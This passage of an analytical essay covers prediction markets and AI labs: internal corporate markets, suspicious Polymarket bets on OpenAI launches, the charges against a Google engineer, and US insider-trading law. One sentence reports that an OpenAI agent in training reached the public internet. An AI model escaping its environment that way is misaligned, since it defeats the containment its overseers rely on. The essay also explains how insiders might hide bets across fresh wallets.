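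With only 57 traders, someone at Firm X who wanted to bet could easily have found nobody on the other side, as happens in the smaller AI contracts on Polymarket. Ford and Firm X avoided this by using an automated market maker, which is software that always quotes a price, raises it when people buy and lowers it when they sell. It followed a formula by the economist Robin Hanson called the logarithmic market scoring rule. On a Yes/No question that opens at 50%, the price after traders have bought a net total of *q* Yes contracts is

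price = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b))

where *b* is a number that the operator chooses. If *b* is 100, a trader who thinks the chance is 80% can buy 139 contracts for 92 units of play money before the price reaches 80%. The operator can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or 69 units, no matter how many people trade. The same formula works with real money. A sponsor who was willing to lose up to $6,900 could set *b* at $10,000, and moving the price from 50% to 80% would then take about $9,200. That would make a thin contract on, say, a training pause much harder to push around, although an insider at the lab might well be the one who collected the sponsor's money.

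### Too optimistic about deadlines

Google employees who traded in the company's internal markets were too optimistic about Google. Cowgill and colleagues found that outcomes good for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. On questions with two possible answers, the better one for Google traded at an average of 46 cents and paid out about 20 cents on average. The bias was stronger on days when Google's shares rose and on the day after, and new employees were especially prone to it.

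In the 2013 draft, nearly all of this bias came from questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no clear bias in forecasts of demand, and traders were slightly pessimistic about news from outside the company. Firm X's traders, who bet only on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, showed almost no bias. An AI model release is a project deadline, so a lab that opened an internal market should probably expect its first prices to overstate the chance of an early release.

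The bias at Google had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Traders who had made money tended to make more, usually by selling outcomes that others were too optimistic about, and those who had lost money tended to stop trading. A new internal market may therefore need to run for a year or two before anyone should rely much on its prices.

Ford's markets on new car features show how inaccurate a new market can be. Staff bet on whether a feature would reach a certain level of interest in a focus group. When staff were divided on a feature, it traded at a middling price, but such features almost never reached that level. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only the first 15 days, because Ford then changed the contracts to pay according to the market's own final price. After that, staff were betting on one another's bets, and no outside result determined the payout.

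### Which insiders made money

At Google, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They bet more optimistically than their colleagues and made no reliable profit. They may have overrated their own team, or they may have wanted managers to see a high price for their project. The traders who profited were experienced programmers at headquarters, who knew a lot about how Google's projects tend to go and had less at stake in any one of them.

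This is quite different from the invented example at the start, in which an employee made $7,000 by betting on a launch date. The stakes probably explain the difference. A Google trader could expect to win between $25 and $100 a quarter, which is little compared with the value of a manager's good opinion. If thousands of dollars had been on offer, the same people would have had a reason to bet on what they knew.

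Cowgill and colleagues also used the bets to trace how opinions spread through the company. At four of Google's US sites, they compared people's positions in the market with the exact locations of their offices. People who shared an office held the most similar positions. The similarity fell with distance along the same floor, and people on different floors agreed no more than people in different cities. Google's US staff changed offices about every 90 days, and the researchers used these moves to rule out the possibility that like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Professional contacts and shared email lists were also linked to similar positions, but less strongly. A lab that bars only its launch team from betting on a release may therefore overlook the people in the next office, who have probably heard about it.

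### Why most of them closed

These markets closed even though their forecasts were good. One problem was that few people traded. Fewer than a quarter of the about 6,400 people with accounts on Google's market ever placed a bet. Chen and Plott also had fewer traders than they wanted. Firm X was the exception. It offered no prizes, but 57 of the 58 employees it invited took part, and they made an average of 220 trades each. Its managers evidently took the market seriously, which seems to have mattered more than prizes such as gift certificates.

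Some managers took unwelcome forecasts well. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its staff had bet heavily against success. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company" and said that the plans had changed. Google made the hire that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known fiasco, though the researchers were not free to name it.

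Closing the market in such a case can make sense for the executives, if not for the shareholders. A forecast of failure gives everyone an early standard for judging them. The executives may also already know about the trouble and prefer that the staff stay hopeful and keep working hard.

Secrecy limited what the markets could cover. If staff bets showed that an important product was about to fail, that knowledge could count as inside information. The company would then have to stop those employees from trading its stock or tell shareholders early. Google left out its advertising revenue for this reason, and some other projects because too few people were allowed to know about them. Even so, the market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals.

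Companies also faced legal obstacles. Ford could not offer prizes to staff outside the United States, and *Private Prediction Markets and the Law* (Bell, 2009) describes risks under US law even for markets that only a firm's own members can join. Google had hoped to open its platform, Prophit, to the public. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) reports that the law and politics of online gambling blocked that plan, and that the company abandoned the project in 2011.

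The hardest problem was getting anyone to act on a price. Ford did at least once, when it dropped plans for a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner after staff bet against them, but that seems to have been unusual. In a 2021 evidence review for Upstart, an AI lending company, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland examined why internal markets so often fail to catch on and advised against starting one in most cases.

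### Google tries again

Google had already started another market, Gleangen, which Dan Schwarz, then a software engineer at the company, launched with colleagues in 2020. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, reported more than 175,000 predictions by over 10,000 employees. The questions covered COVID-19, engineering milestones and trends in new technology. A Lifeboat Foundation biography of Schwarz gives later figures of over 15,000 users and over 1,000 traders a month, so even in a successful market most users were probably inactive in any given month.

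The new design was easier to use. An employee could click to say that the current estimate was too low or too high, or enter a range and a level of confidence. The software turned these answers into buy and sell offers and matched them. Successful forecasters won badges and could place larger bets, which gave them more influence on the estimate.

Schwarz and Taylor compared the estimates on the first 200 probability questions with what happened, and judged the market "fairly accurate". *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that outsiders can't check this properly because most of the questions were about Google's secrets. Schwarz later said that employees made plenty of predictions, but the team had trouble turning them into anything decision-makers could use.

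In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), Schwarz referred to Google's "current internal prediction market". Google owns Google DeepMind, so at least one major AI developer apparently has such a market today. It is not publicly known whether staff can bet on the release of Google's own models. Other labs may also have internal markets, since companies have little reason to announce them.

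A lab's staff could bet on much better questions than those on Polymarket. In his Asterisk essay, Schwarz judged the public AI markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. He told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that the main obstacle was a shortage of good questions, and that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on the future of AI. Outsiders have to bet on something a public source can settle, such as a place on a leaderboard. Inside a lab, staff could bet on whether a model will pass a particular safety test by a particular date, and the people who run the test could settle the question.

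### Publishing the price later

Insiders can do much less harm in an internal market than in a public one. An employee who knows the launch date wins a few raffle tickets from colleagues instead of thousands of dollars from strangers, and rival labs don't see the price jump. The prizes are also too small to tempt many people to delay a project to win a bet, a danger that the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen have modeled.

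But an internal market can create a new leak. Google put its prices on the home page of its internal website, where any employee could look them up. If a lab did the same, an employee who might otherwise have heard only a rumor could see an internal price of 90% for a launch this month and buy the same outcome on Polymarket at 40 cents. A lab would need to forbid such trades and perhaps limit who could see certain prices, which would leave the market with fewer traders.

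The public learns nothing from an internal market if its prices stay secret. As a compromise, the lab could publish them after a delay. Suppose staff can bet on whether the next model will pass its safety tests by 30 September, and the lab publishes each day's price 90 days later. A price of 35% on 1 September would become public on 30 November, too late to help anyone bet on the launch. It would still be useful if executives had told customers throughout September that everything was on track, because it would show that staff had doubted this. After a few years, anyone could check how well calibrated the staff were. A three-month-old price would also still be a useful forecast on slow questions, such as whether a model will have some dangerous ability by the end of 2028.

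A fixed delay would not suit every question. A launch date stops being secret on launch day, but a price that points to a security hole is dangerous until the hole is fixed. For such questions, the lab could wait until then to publish the price, and an outsider could confirm that it was not stalling.

Google's internal market is the nearest thing to a precedent. The company gave researchers anonymized records of the market, and they published their first results in January 2008, about three months after the last trades they studied. The results showed that Google's staff were too optimistic about deadlines, but did not identify which projects were late.

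A lab would have strong reasons to refuse anything more detailed. Executives who dislike a gloomy forecast that only their staff can see would dislike it more if it appeared in a newspaper. After an accident, the victims' lawyers could cite an old market price that implied a 40% chance of it as evidence that the company had known of the danger. Shareholders might ask why they had not been told sooner. Staff might also bet differently if they expected the public to see the result. In a market as small as Hewlett-Packard's, which once had only seven active traders, colleagues might guess who had bet on failure.

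A lab that voluntarily published prices from its internal market could pick the questions that made it look good. To prevent this, it would have to commit to a list of questions in advance and publish every price, including those from markets it later closed. Alternatively, a regulator could see the prices immediately and keep them confidential. The regulator would then learn what the engineers expect as well as what the executives who sign the lab's reports say, but only while the engineers were willing to bet on bad news that might prompt an inspection.

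## The bets on OpenAI's launches

OpenAI has dismissed one employee for using its secrets to bet on prediction markets. Outsiders have also flagged dozens of well-timed bets on the company's products, but they don't know who placed them. News reports tend to mention the two together, although no public evidence connects them.

### From Altman's return to a dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two days later, someone opened a Polymarket account and placed a large bet that Altman would return. The bettor made more than $16,000 and never used the account to bet again, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. An insider might have known how the talks over Altman's return were going, but not how they would end, since the board chose a different interim chief executive that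 weekend. Newspapers were also covering the talks, so an outsider willing to take the risk could have made the same bet.

The largest cluster of bets came before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser in October 2025. Matt Saincome, chief executive of the financial data company Unusual Whales, counted 13 wallets with no trading history that staked $309,486 on the right outcome in the last 40 hours, an average of about $23,800 each. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) called the trades "coordinated", but the ledger can't show that they were. The stake is also a poor guide to the winnings, which depend on the price the wallets paid. They would have made about $309,000 at 50 cents a contract, but only about $34,000 at 90 cents.

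In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000, according to an analysis of their displayed trades by The Information, a technology news site. They had placed their bets over roughly the previous week, when the press was already predicting an imminent launch, so these bets needed less inside knowledge than the browser bets did.

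*Wired* reported the dismissal in February 2026. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff earlier that year that an employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", and gave Polymarket as an example. This is good evidence that at least one person at OpenAI used its confidential information to bet. But OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal doesn't show that this person owned any of the wallets described above. OpenAI also didn't explain how it caught the employee. It may have had evidence that an analyst couldn't find on a blockchain, such as messages or a confession.

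The most serious case at an AI company since then has been at Google, where prosecutors charged an engineer over Polymarket bets.

### How Unusual Whales chose the wallets

Unusual Whales searched Polymarket's public ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, counting each wallet's holding in one contract as a position. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5, OpenAI's browser and the video generator Sora, and on whether Altman would keep his job. According to Slashdot, Unusual Whales considered the account's age, its trading history and the significance of the investment, among other factors.

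These signs are worth looking for, but they also fit people with no inside information. An employee who wants to hide a bet will probably open a new account and use it only when there is a secret to trade on. Someone who already knows the answer can also afford to bet more than someone who is guessing. But Polymarket was attracting many new users in 2025, so a new account was not unusual. A fan of OpenAI may have no interest in betting on anything else, and a bet that looks reckless may be a small sum to the person making it.

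The 77 flagged positions were spread over 60 wallets, so at least 43 of the wallets had only one. A single good bet can easily be luck, unlike ten correct bets in a row on launches from the same wallet.

Even an accurate screen can flag mostly innocent people when insiders are rare. Suppose 5,000 wallets bet on OpenAI and 20 of them belong to insiders (these figures are invented). A screen that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 16 insiders and about 50 innocent traders, so about three-quarters of the people flagged will be innocent. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, it will flag about five innocent traders, and their share will fall to about a quarter. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without checking many flagged wallets against their owners' identities.

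The 13 browser wallets are more suspicious than most because they appeared so close together. Saincome called the clustering "the tell". The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many new wallets bet the other way in the same 40 hours. Thirteen on the winning side would be remarkable if there was only one on the losing side, but if there were 50, the winners may have been the luckier part of a crowd attracted by news of a launch.

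The 13 wallets also need not belong to 13 insiders. One employee could have split a large bet among several wallets to attract less attention, or strangers could have copied one insider's bet. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit that studied bets on military operations, warned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets on Polymarket, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). A trader who copies an insider may end up with the same well-timed position without having any inside information.

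In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, the law professors Mitts and Ofir ran a much larger search for informed trading on Polymarket and had similar reservations. They could not see a trader's whole portfolio, so a bet that looked prescient might have been a hedge. For example, a company that would lose business to a ChatGPT browser could bet on the launch to offset some of the loss. They also accepted that some patterns might be coincidences. Even so, they thought the patterns unusual enough to deserve serious scrutiny, and the browser bets surely deserve it too.

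To find out whether a trader had access to the launch date, someone would have to combine two sets of records. The lab knows who had access, but usually can't tell who owns a wallet. An exchange that sold the trader the cryptocurrency may know the owner's name. An investigator with the power to demand records could get both sets.

### What the labs forbid

OpenAI apparently lets employees bet on its launches if they have no inside knowledge of them. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood said staff may not use "confidential OpenAI information for personal gain", whether in prediction markets or elsewhere. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently updated its policy to make this explicit, and then fired the worker. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* described the rule as barring only trades in which inside knowledge gives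 an unfair advantage.

The same wording forbids some bets on rivals. A researcher who has seen an unreleased GPT model's test scores and bets that Google will lose first place on a leaderboard is using OpenAI's information, even if the contract names only Google. The same researcher could bet on Google's next release after reading public rumors. It is less clear whether the researcher could bet after a friend at Google reveals the date, because that secret belongs to Google.

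Wood's statement covers only employees. The full policy may go further, but the statement doesn't cover contractors or a spouse who overhears a launch date. A secret could realistically get out through either. The bets on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, for example, began with a remark by his stepson. The modest profits on GPT-5.2 are also a reason to look beyond the lab's engineers, many of whom earn several hundred thousand dollars a year and would be risking that for a few thousand.

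Apple's new rule shows how a company can close some of these gaps. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported the rule in November. According to iTouch.hu's *Apple új tiltása az előrejelző piacokra vonatkozóan* (2026), it covers directors, officers, employees, independent contractors and consultants, as well as relatives who live with them or depend on them financially. It also protects information about other companies, such as suppliers and partners. Like OpenAI, Apple still allows bets that use no confidential information.

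Google had no comment when Semafor asked about prediction markets in March 2026. Few of the more than 100 companies that Semafor contacted had explicit rules on them, although a general ban on using one's position for personal gain, such as United Airlines', would cover bets made on inside information. Anthropic's staff may not trade Kalshi's contract on training pauses, whatever Anthropic's own rules are, but they could place a similar bet on Polymarket.

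Outside evaluators are a harder case. Labs often let other organizations test a model before release, so the testers know that it exists, how well it performs and perhaps when it will launch. They don't work for the lab, so a rule for its employees doesn't bind them. Their obligations come from their own employer and from the confidentiality agreement they sign. The employment law firm Littler advises that such agreements may need updating for prediction markets. A bet doesn't obviously disclose anything, so if an agreement only forbids revealing information, a tester could argue that silently buying Yes is allowed. The tester couldn't argue this if the agreement allowed the information to be used only for the evaluation.

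Auditors, too, see the secrets of companies they don't work for. Tupikova (September 2026) reported on a case of alleged betting in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*. An evaluator that tests models for several labs is in a similar position, and it needs a rule on betting that covers all of them.

Some companies have chosen broader bans. Intelligize reports that the gunmaker Smith & Wesson prohibits any position in a prediction market connected to the company, and that the data storage company Seagate prohibits "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject". Cohen (2026) reported in *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* that Goldman Sachs has banned its employees from certain prediction markets. A broad ban is easier to enforce because the employer has to prove only that the employee placed the bet, not what the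 employee knew at the time.

A lab could go further and forbid its staff to bet on any AI contract. The ban would cover bets on rivals' products and bets based on secrets heard from friends. It would also keep out some of the people who understand AI best, including those who would have used only their general expertise. Most AI contracts are thinly traded, so losing these people could make the forecasts noticeably worse. That seems acceptable for a launch date, because expertise helps little with guessing the week. It matters more for a slow question, such as whether any model will pass a hard benchmark by the end of next year, and there a ban only on using confidential information may be the better rule.

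A ban on betting will not stop an employee from giving the secret to someone else. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), advises companies to tell employees and contractors not to trade on what they learn at work or help others do so. Intelligize adds that the firm recommends requiring people in sensitive roles to disclose their accounts. Disclosure would take away the excuse of not knowing the rule, though it would not catch a determined cheat with a secret wallet.

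### What the public got in return

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed bets, saying in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If the people who bet on the browser's launch were insiders, the public got at most 40 hours' notice of it. The public got perhaps a week's notice of GPT-5.2, and part of that came from the press.

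Hardly anyone could have used the advance notice. An ordinary person gains nothing from learning on Sunday that a new browser will arrive on Tuesday. A company that builds products on OpenAI's models might have put off a decision for a few days, but it could not have learned from the market price what GPT-5.2 would cost or how well it would work. An investor who guessed that the browser would hurt Google could have sold Google's shares in time, but only by passing the loss on to whoever bought them. Rival labs were best placed to benefit, because they could have moved their own announcements.

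Insiders also have reasons to give the public little warning. Their buying raises the price of their next contract, so they do best if nobody notices them. Waiting until the last days reduces the risk that the launch slips after they have bet. Splitting the money between several wallets makes it less obvious that one confident person is buying. The public learns most from an insider who trades early and carelessly, and that insider is also the easiest to catch.

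Coplan's argument is stronger when a company would otherwise hide the news. In September 2026, OpenAI took five days to announce that an AI agent in training had reached the public internet. Early notice of that would have been far more useful than early notice of a browser launch. But an employee who went to a regulator or a journalist could have explained what had happened, which a market price cannot do, and would not have taken money from traders.

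The $13,000 that the four accounts made on GPT-5.2 came from people who had bet against a release by 13 December. Mitts and Ofir describe such profits as transfers from uninformed ordinary participants to people with inside information. Polymarket's users could have known that insiders might be trading, which is a reason to be cautious about betting against a launch in its final days, but it doesn't entitle an employee to use an employer's secret to take their money.

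OpenAI's own losses are harder to estimate. Mitts and Ofir treat the browser launch as a corporate trade secret, and a leak could have spoiled the announcement or helped a competitor prepare for it. Littler suggests that employers watch prediction markets, because a large swing may be a sign that someone has leaked confidential information, but competitors can watch the same prices. Still, a leaked launch date is useful only until the launch, and journalists often publish such dates anyway, so these bets probably did little commercial damage.

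The damage to trust inside a lab could last longer. After a suspicious win, everyone who knew the launch date becomes a suspect, including people who never placed a bet. The lab could tell fewer people next time, but those who check the model's safety, prepare for attacks and arrange outside tests need to know the date, and they have less time for that work if they find out later.

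## The Google engineer charged over Polymarket bets

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using the company's secrets to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The secrets concerned celebrities, not AI, but an engineer who bet on a lab's launch date could face the same charges. No court has convicted Spagnuolo, and this account of his trades comes from the government's complaints.

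### What the complaints allege

Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's top trending searches. Around October 2025, Polymarket opened contracts on who would be on it. Spagnuolo already had a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon, according to *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), an analysis of the complaints by the law firm Sidley. Between 15 October and 4 December, he allegedly looked up the unpublished rankings in an internal Google tool at least twice and bet shortly afterwards. The tool displayed "Google Confidential" in red, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

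He allegedly first bet that Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's data changed. Entrepreneur reports that he put $381 on d4vd three hours after looking at the data, when Polymarket's odds on the singer were close to zero. Each winning contract pays $1, so a winning $381 bet would pay $38,100 at a price of one cent per contract, or $381,000 at a tenth of a cent.

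Entrepreneur calls this his most lucrative bet, but that is probably true only per dollar staked. He put most of the money on bets that particular people would not come first. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the criminal complaint's figures for four of these bets, and the profits can be calculated from the stakes and prices.

| Bet on No | Staked | Average price of No | Profit if No won |
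|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is the most-searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV is the most-searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is the most-searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | $88,000 |

If all four bets won, they made about $793,000, two-thirds of the total profit. Prosecutors said the account bet on outcomes "that the market treated as unlikely", which is true of the d4vd bet but not of these four. Someone who knows the winner also knows that everyone else will lose, and can usually bet much more on those losses before the price moves. An investigator who looked only for successful long shots would have missed most of the money.

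The account staked $2,754,092 on about 25 outcomes. In its civil complaint, the CFTC alleges that the account traded at least 23 contracts with "near-perfect accuracy", according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*.

Some reports said that AlphaRaccoon had also bet on releases of Gemini, Google's AI model. Those bets would be more relevant to AI markets, but they don't seem to be part of the case. The $2.75 million and the $1.2 million both relate to bets on Year in Search, and neither the prosecutors' press release nor Sidley's analysis mentions Gemini.

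### How investigators found a suspect

Edelstein (2026) reports in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that people were already asking in December 2025 whether the account belonged to a Google insider. Spagnuolo allegedly responded by removing the username from the account, but the trades remained on the public ledger. Polymarket says it referred the trader to the authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026).

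Unlike the analysts who studied the OpenAI bets, investigators in this case could compare the ledger with the employer's records. The ledger shows when AlphaRaccoon bet, and Sidley notes that the complaint relies heavily on Google's documents and staff. A bet placed three hours after a particular employee looked up the answer is much stronger evidence than a new account or a lucky streak.

Google said the tool was "available to all employees", according to Feedbagel's *Google employee charged with insider trading*. Any employee could therefore have made the same bets, and a rule covering only the Year in Search team would have missed nearly everyone with access.

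Spagnuolo appeared before a judge in Manhattan on the day prosecutors announced the charges, and the court set a $1 million bond. The commodities fraud charge carries up to 10 years in prison, and the wire fraud and money laundering charges carry up to 20 each. The CFTC also wants him to give up the profits, pay penalties and stop trading, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that the former Google engineer's lawyers later told a judge about several defenses they were considering. The case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

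### Three Supreme Court cases

US law generally allows people to trade with someone who knows less than they do. The Supreme Court set the limits on this in three cases about company shares.

Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that produced documents for takeover bids. The documents left out the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought their shares and made about $30,000. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Court overturned his conviction because staying silent is fraud only if the trader has a duty to speak, and he owed no such duty to the shareholders who sold to him.

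In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company had told Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst, that the company was a huge fraud. Dirks investigated and told his clients, who sold their shares. The Court ruled that someone who receives a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it, for some personal benefit, and the recipient knew or should have known this. Even giving the tip as a gift to a friend can count as a benefit. The officer wanted to expose the fraud, so Dirks was not liable.

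The third defendant, James O'Hagan, was a partner at a law firm whose client was preparing a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He made over $4.3 million by trading Pillsbury shares and options. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information. The Google case is based on this misappropriation theory. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* identifies Google as the alleged victim, even though other traders lost the money.

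Under the misappropriation theory, O'Hagan would not have deceived his firm and its client if he had told them he was going to trade. If an AI lab openly allowed its staff to bet on its secrets, a misappropriation case against them would therefore be very difficult, even though the people on the other side of the bets would lose just as much.

### From shares to event contracts

An event contract usually isn't a security, because it gives its owner no share in a business and none of its debt. But a contract on an event at a single company can count as one, a "security-based swap", if the event directly affects the company's finances. A contract on a lab's quarterly revenue might qualify if the lab has issued securities. A contract on a release date probably doesn't, though a lawyer could argue that it does if the product brings in most of the company's revenue.

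Most event contracts fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, including the CFTC's Rule 180.1. The CFTC adopted the rule in 2011 and modeled it on the main securities fraud rule. It prohibits deception in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities, but doesn't require traders to disclose what they know unless their own statements would otherwise be misleading. A farmer who can see that the harvest will be poor may trade wheat futures without telling anyone. Commodity markets exist partly for businesses like the farmer's, and requiring equal information would drive them out.

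To win a misappropriation case under Rule 180.1, the government has to show roughly that:

1. the contract is a swap or something else that the rule covers;
2. the trader had inside information;
3. the trader owed a duty to the owner of the information (or obtained it by deception);
4. the trader broke that duty by using the information to trade;
5. the trader acted intentionally or recklessly.

If the allegations are true, the last four look fairly easy to prove against Spagnuolo, but the first is harder. The Act's definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sidley doubts that a celebrity ranking fits this definition as well as the event a US soldier allegedly bet on, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His capture could affect oil prices, while the ranking seems to affect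 mainly Google's own revenue.

The courts have not settled what counts as a swap. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). The same question is open in the soldier's trial, where jury selection began on 7 December (ABC News, 2026, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*). A contract on a major AI release should be easier for the government to classify as a swap than one on Year in Search, since a launch can affect rivals' share prices and what thousands of businesses spend on software. A contract on which chatbot tops a leaderboard looks more like the celebrity ranking.

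Spagnuolo could also argue that US law doesn't apply to him. He is an Italian citizen who lives in Switzerland, and Polymarket's main site operates offshore and officially bars US customers. The Act covers foreign swaps only if they have a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce. The government can respond that Google is American, that some Americans get around Polymarket's ban, and that one of the two companies that run the site is a Delaware corporation, as the CFTC (2026) noted in its complaint against the soldier. The other company is Panamanian. Lawyers at Akin expect the Google case to help clarify how far the Act reaches (*Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, Law360). An engineer at Google DeepMind's London headquarters might be able to use this defense, though an engineer at a San Francisco lab hardly could.

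### When a secret counts as property

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The charge doesn't depend on whether a contract is a swap, but the government has to show that the secret was the company's property.

Nathaniel Chastain worked at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles called NFTs. He knew which NFTs OpenSea would feature on its home page and bought them beforehand. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, but in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in *United States v. Chastain* because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury when confidential business information counts as property. The law firm Sidley reads the decision as requiring that the information have economic value of its own to the company and that its misuse cause commercial harm. The list of featured NFTs was not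 central to OpenSea's business.

Prosecutors seem to have written the Google complaint with *Chastain* in mind. According to Sidley, they allege that Google spends heavily on Year in Search, that the campaign brings in advertising revenue, and that an early leak could reduce that revenue. But Google's statement may help the defense. Feedbagel quotes the company as calling the information "marketing material", and a jury may wonder how valuable it was if every employee could look it up. That argument wouldn't help much against the Rule 180.1 charge, which doesn't require the information to be property.

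An AI lab's training methods and model weights would almost certainly pass the *Chastain* test. Unreleased test scores might, if a rival could use them to plan its own launch. A launch date is more doubtful, because the lab would have to show that a leak would harm it. Sidley warns that to prove information has value to a company, investigators may need to examine the company's revenue model and competitive strategy. A lab that discovers an employee's $7,000 bet may choose to dismiss the employee quietly rather than have its executives explain its launch plans in court.

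### Four people who know about a launch

Suppose the earlier invented contract, on whether a lab will release a model by the end of the month, counts as a swap and US law applies. Four people each buy 10,000 Yes contracts at an average of 30 cents, spending $3,000 and making a profit of $7,000.

The lab's engineer is probably liable because the launch date is confidential, the engineer has promised not to use such information for personal gain, and the secret bet deceives the employer. The small profit is no defense, though it makes a prosecution less likely. Telling a friend to place the bet would not help. If courts apply *Dirks*, both are liable when the engineer meant the tip as a gift and the friend knew where it came from.

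An outside evaluator who tests the model before release is probably liable too. O'Hagan was liable even though he did not work for the company whose plans he used. Again, the case is weaker if the confidentiality agreement forbids only disclosure. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed an insider trading case against the investor Mark Cuban, ruling that agreeing to keep information secret did not amount to agreeing not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

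Suppose an electrician at a data center sees a work order saying that the lab needs extra servers for a public launch on the 28th. The electrician is in much the same position as Chiarella. The Supreme Court overturned Chiarella's conviction partly because the jury had not considered whether he defrauded his employer, and after *O'Hagan* he would probably lose. The electrician is likely to be liable if an employment contract or the site's rules protect customers' information. But the lab may have hired a data-center company that hired a subcontractor that hired the electrician, and one of them may have forgotten to ask for a promise of confidentiality. A self-employed electrician who never made that promise has a reasonable defense. So does one who merely noticed a lot of deliveries, since they may reveal too little about the launch to count as inside information.

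The last person is an analyst who finds the new model's name in the lab's published code and knows that the lab's earlier launches came within days of such a change. The analyst is almost certainly not liable, because they deceived nobody and broke no promise. Traders on the other side lose the same $7,000 as they would to the engineer, but prediction markets are supposed to reward this kind of research.

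The analyst's position would change if a friend at the lab had said where to look, or if the code had been behind a login. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a hacker who owes nobody a duty can still commit securities fraud by impersonating someone to gain access. The court was less sure about a hacker who only exploits a weakness in a program, which may be theft rather than deception. Guessing the address of an unlisted web page is probably closer to exploiting a weakness than to impersonation.

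### Does existing law work?

The charges give some support to the view that existing law is enough. Prosecutors didn't need a new law to bring them, less than six months after the bets paid out, against a foreign resident using a pseudonym on an offshore site. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. The KPMG charges that Tupikova reported suggest that more cases will follow. Employees can learn from such cases that a bet on Polymarket can lead to prison.

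But AlphaRaccoon was unusually easy to notice. The account staked $2.75 million on a single company's announcement, got nearly every answer right, and became the subject of public speculation. The engineer in the invented example, who makes one $3,000 bet from a new wallet, would attract far less attention. After Spagnuolo's arrest, Polymarket boasted that its referrals had led to "2 out of 2 arrests in this industry". Two arrests is a small number when a single analysis had already flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI alone, even if many of those belonged to innocent traders. If courts decide that these contracts are not swaps, prosecutors would also be unable to use Rule 180.1. They would then depend largely on wire fraud charges, and *Chastain* makes bets on launch dates harder to prosecute that way.

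The second reading seems more accurate, because one arrest tells us almost nothing about how many insiders bet without being caught. Still, the law can deter people without catching many of them. An engineer who could gain $7,000 but would lose a $300,000 salary if caught should refuse the bet once the chance of getting caught is above about 2%, even ignoring the risk of prison. For a contractor who earns $60,000, the chance would have to be above about 10%. The threat of prosecution may therefore deter the highly paid staff whom labs already watch more than the contractors whom lab rules often don't cover.

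## What Polymarket's full trading record shows about insiders

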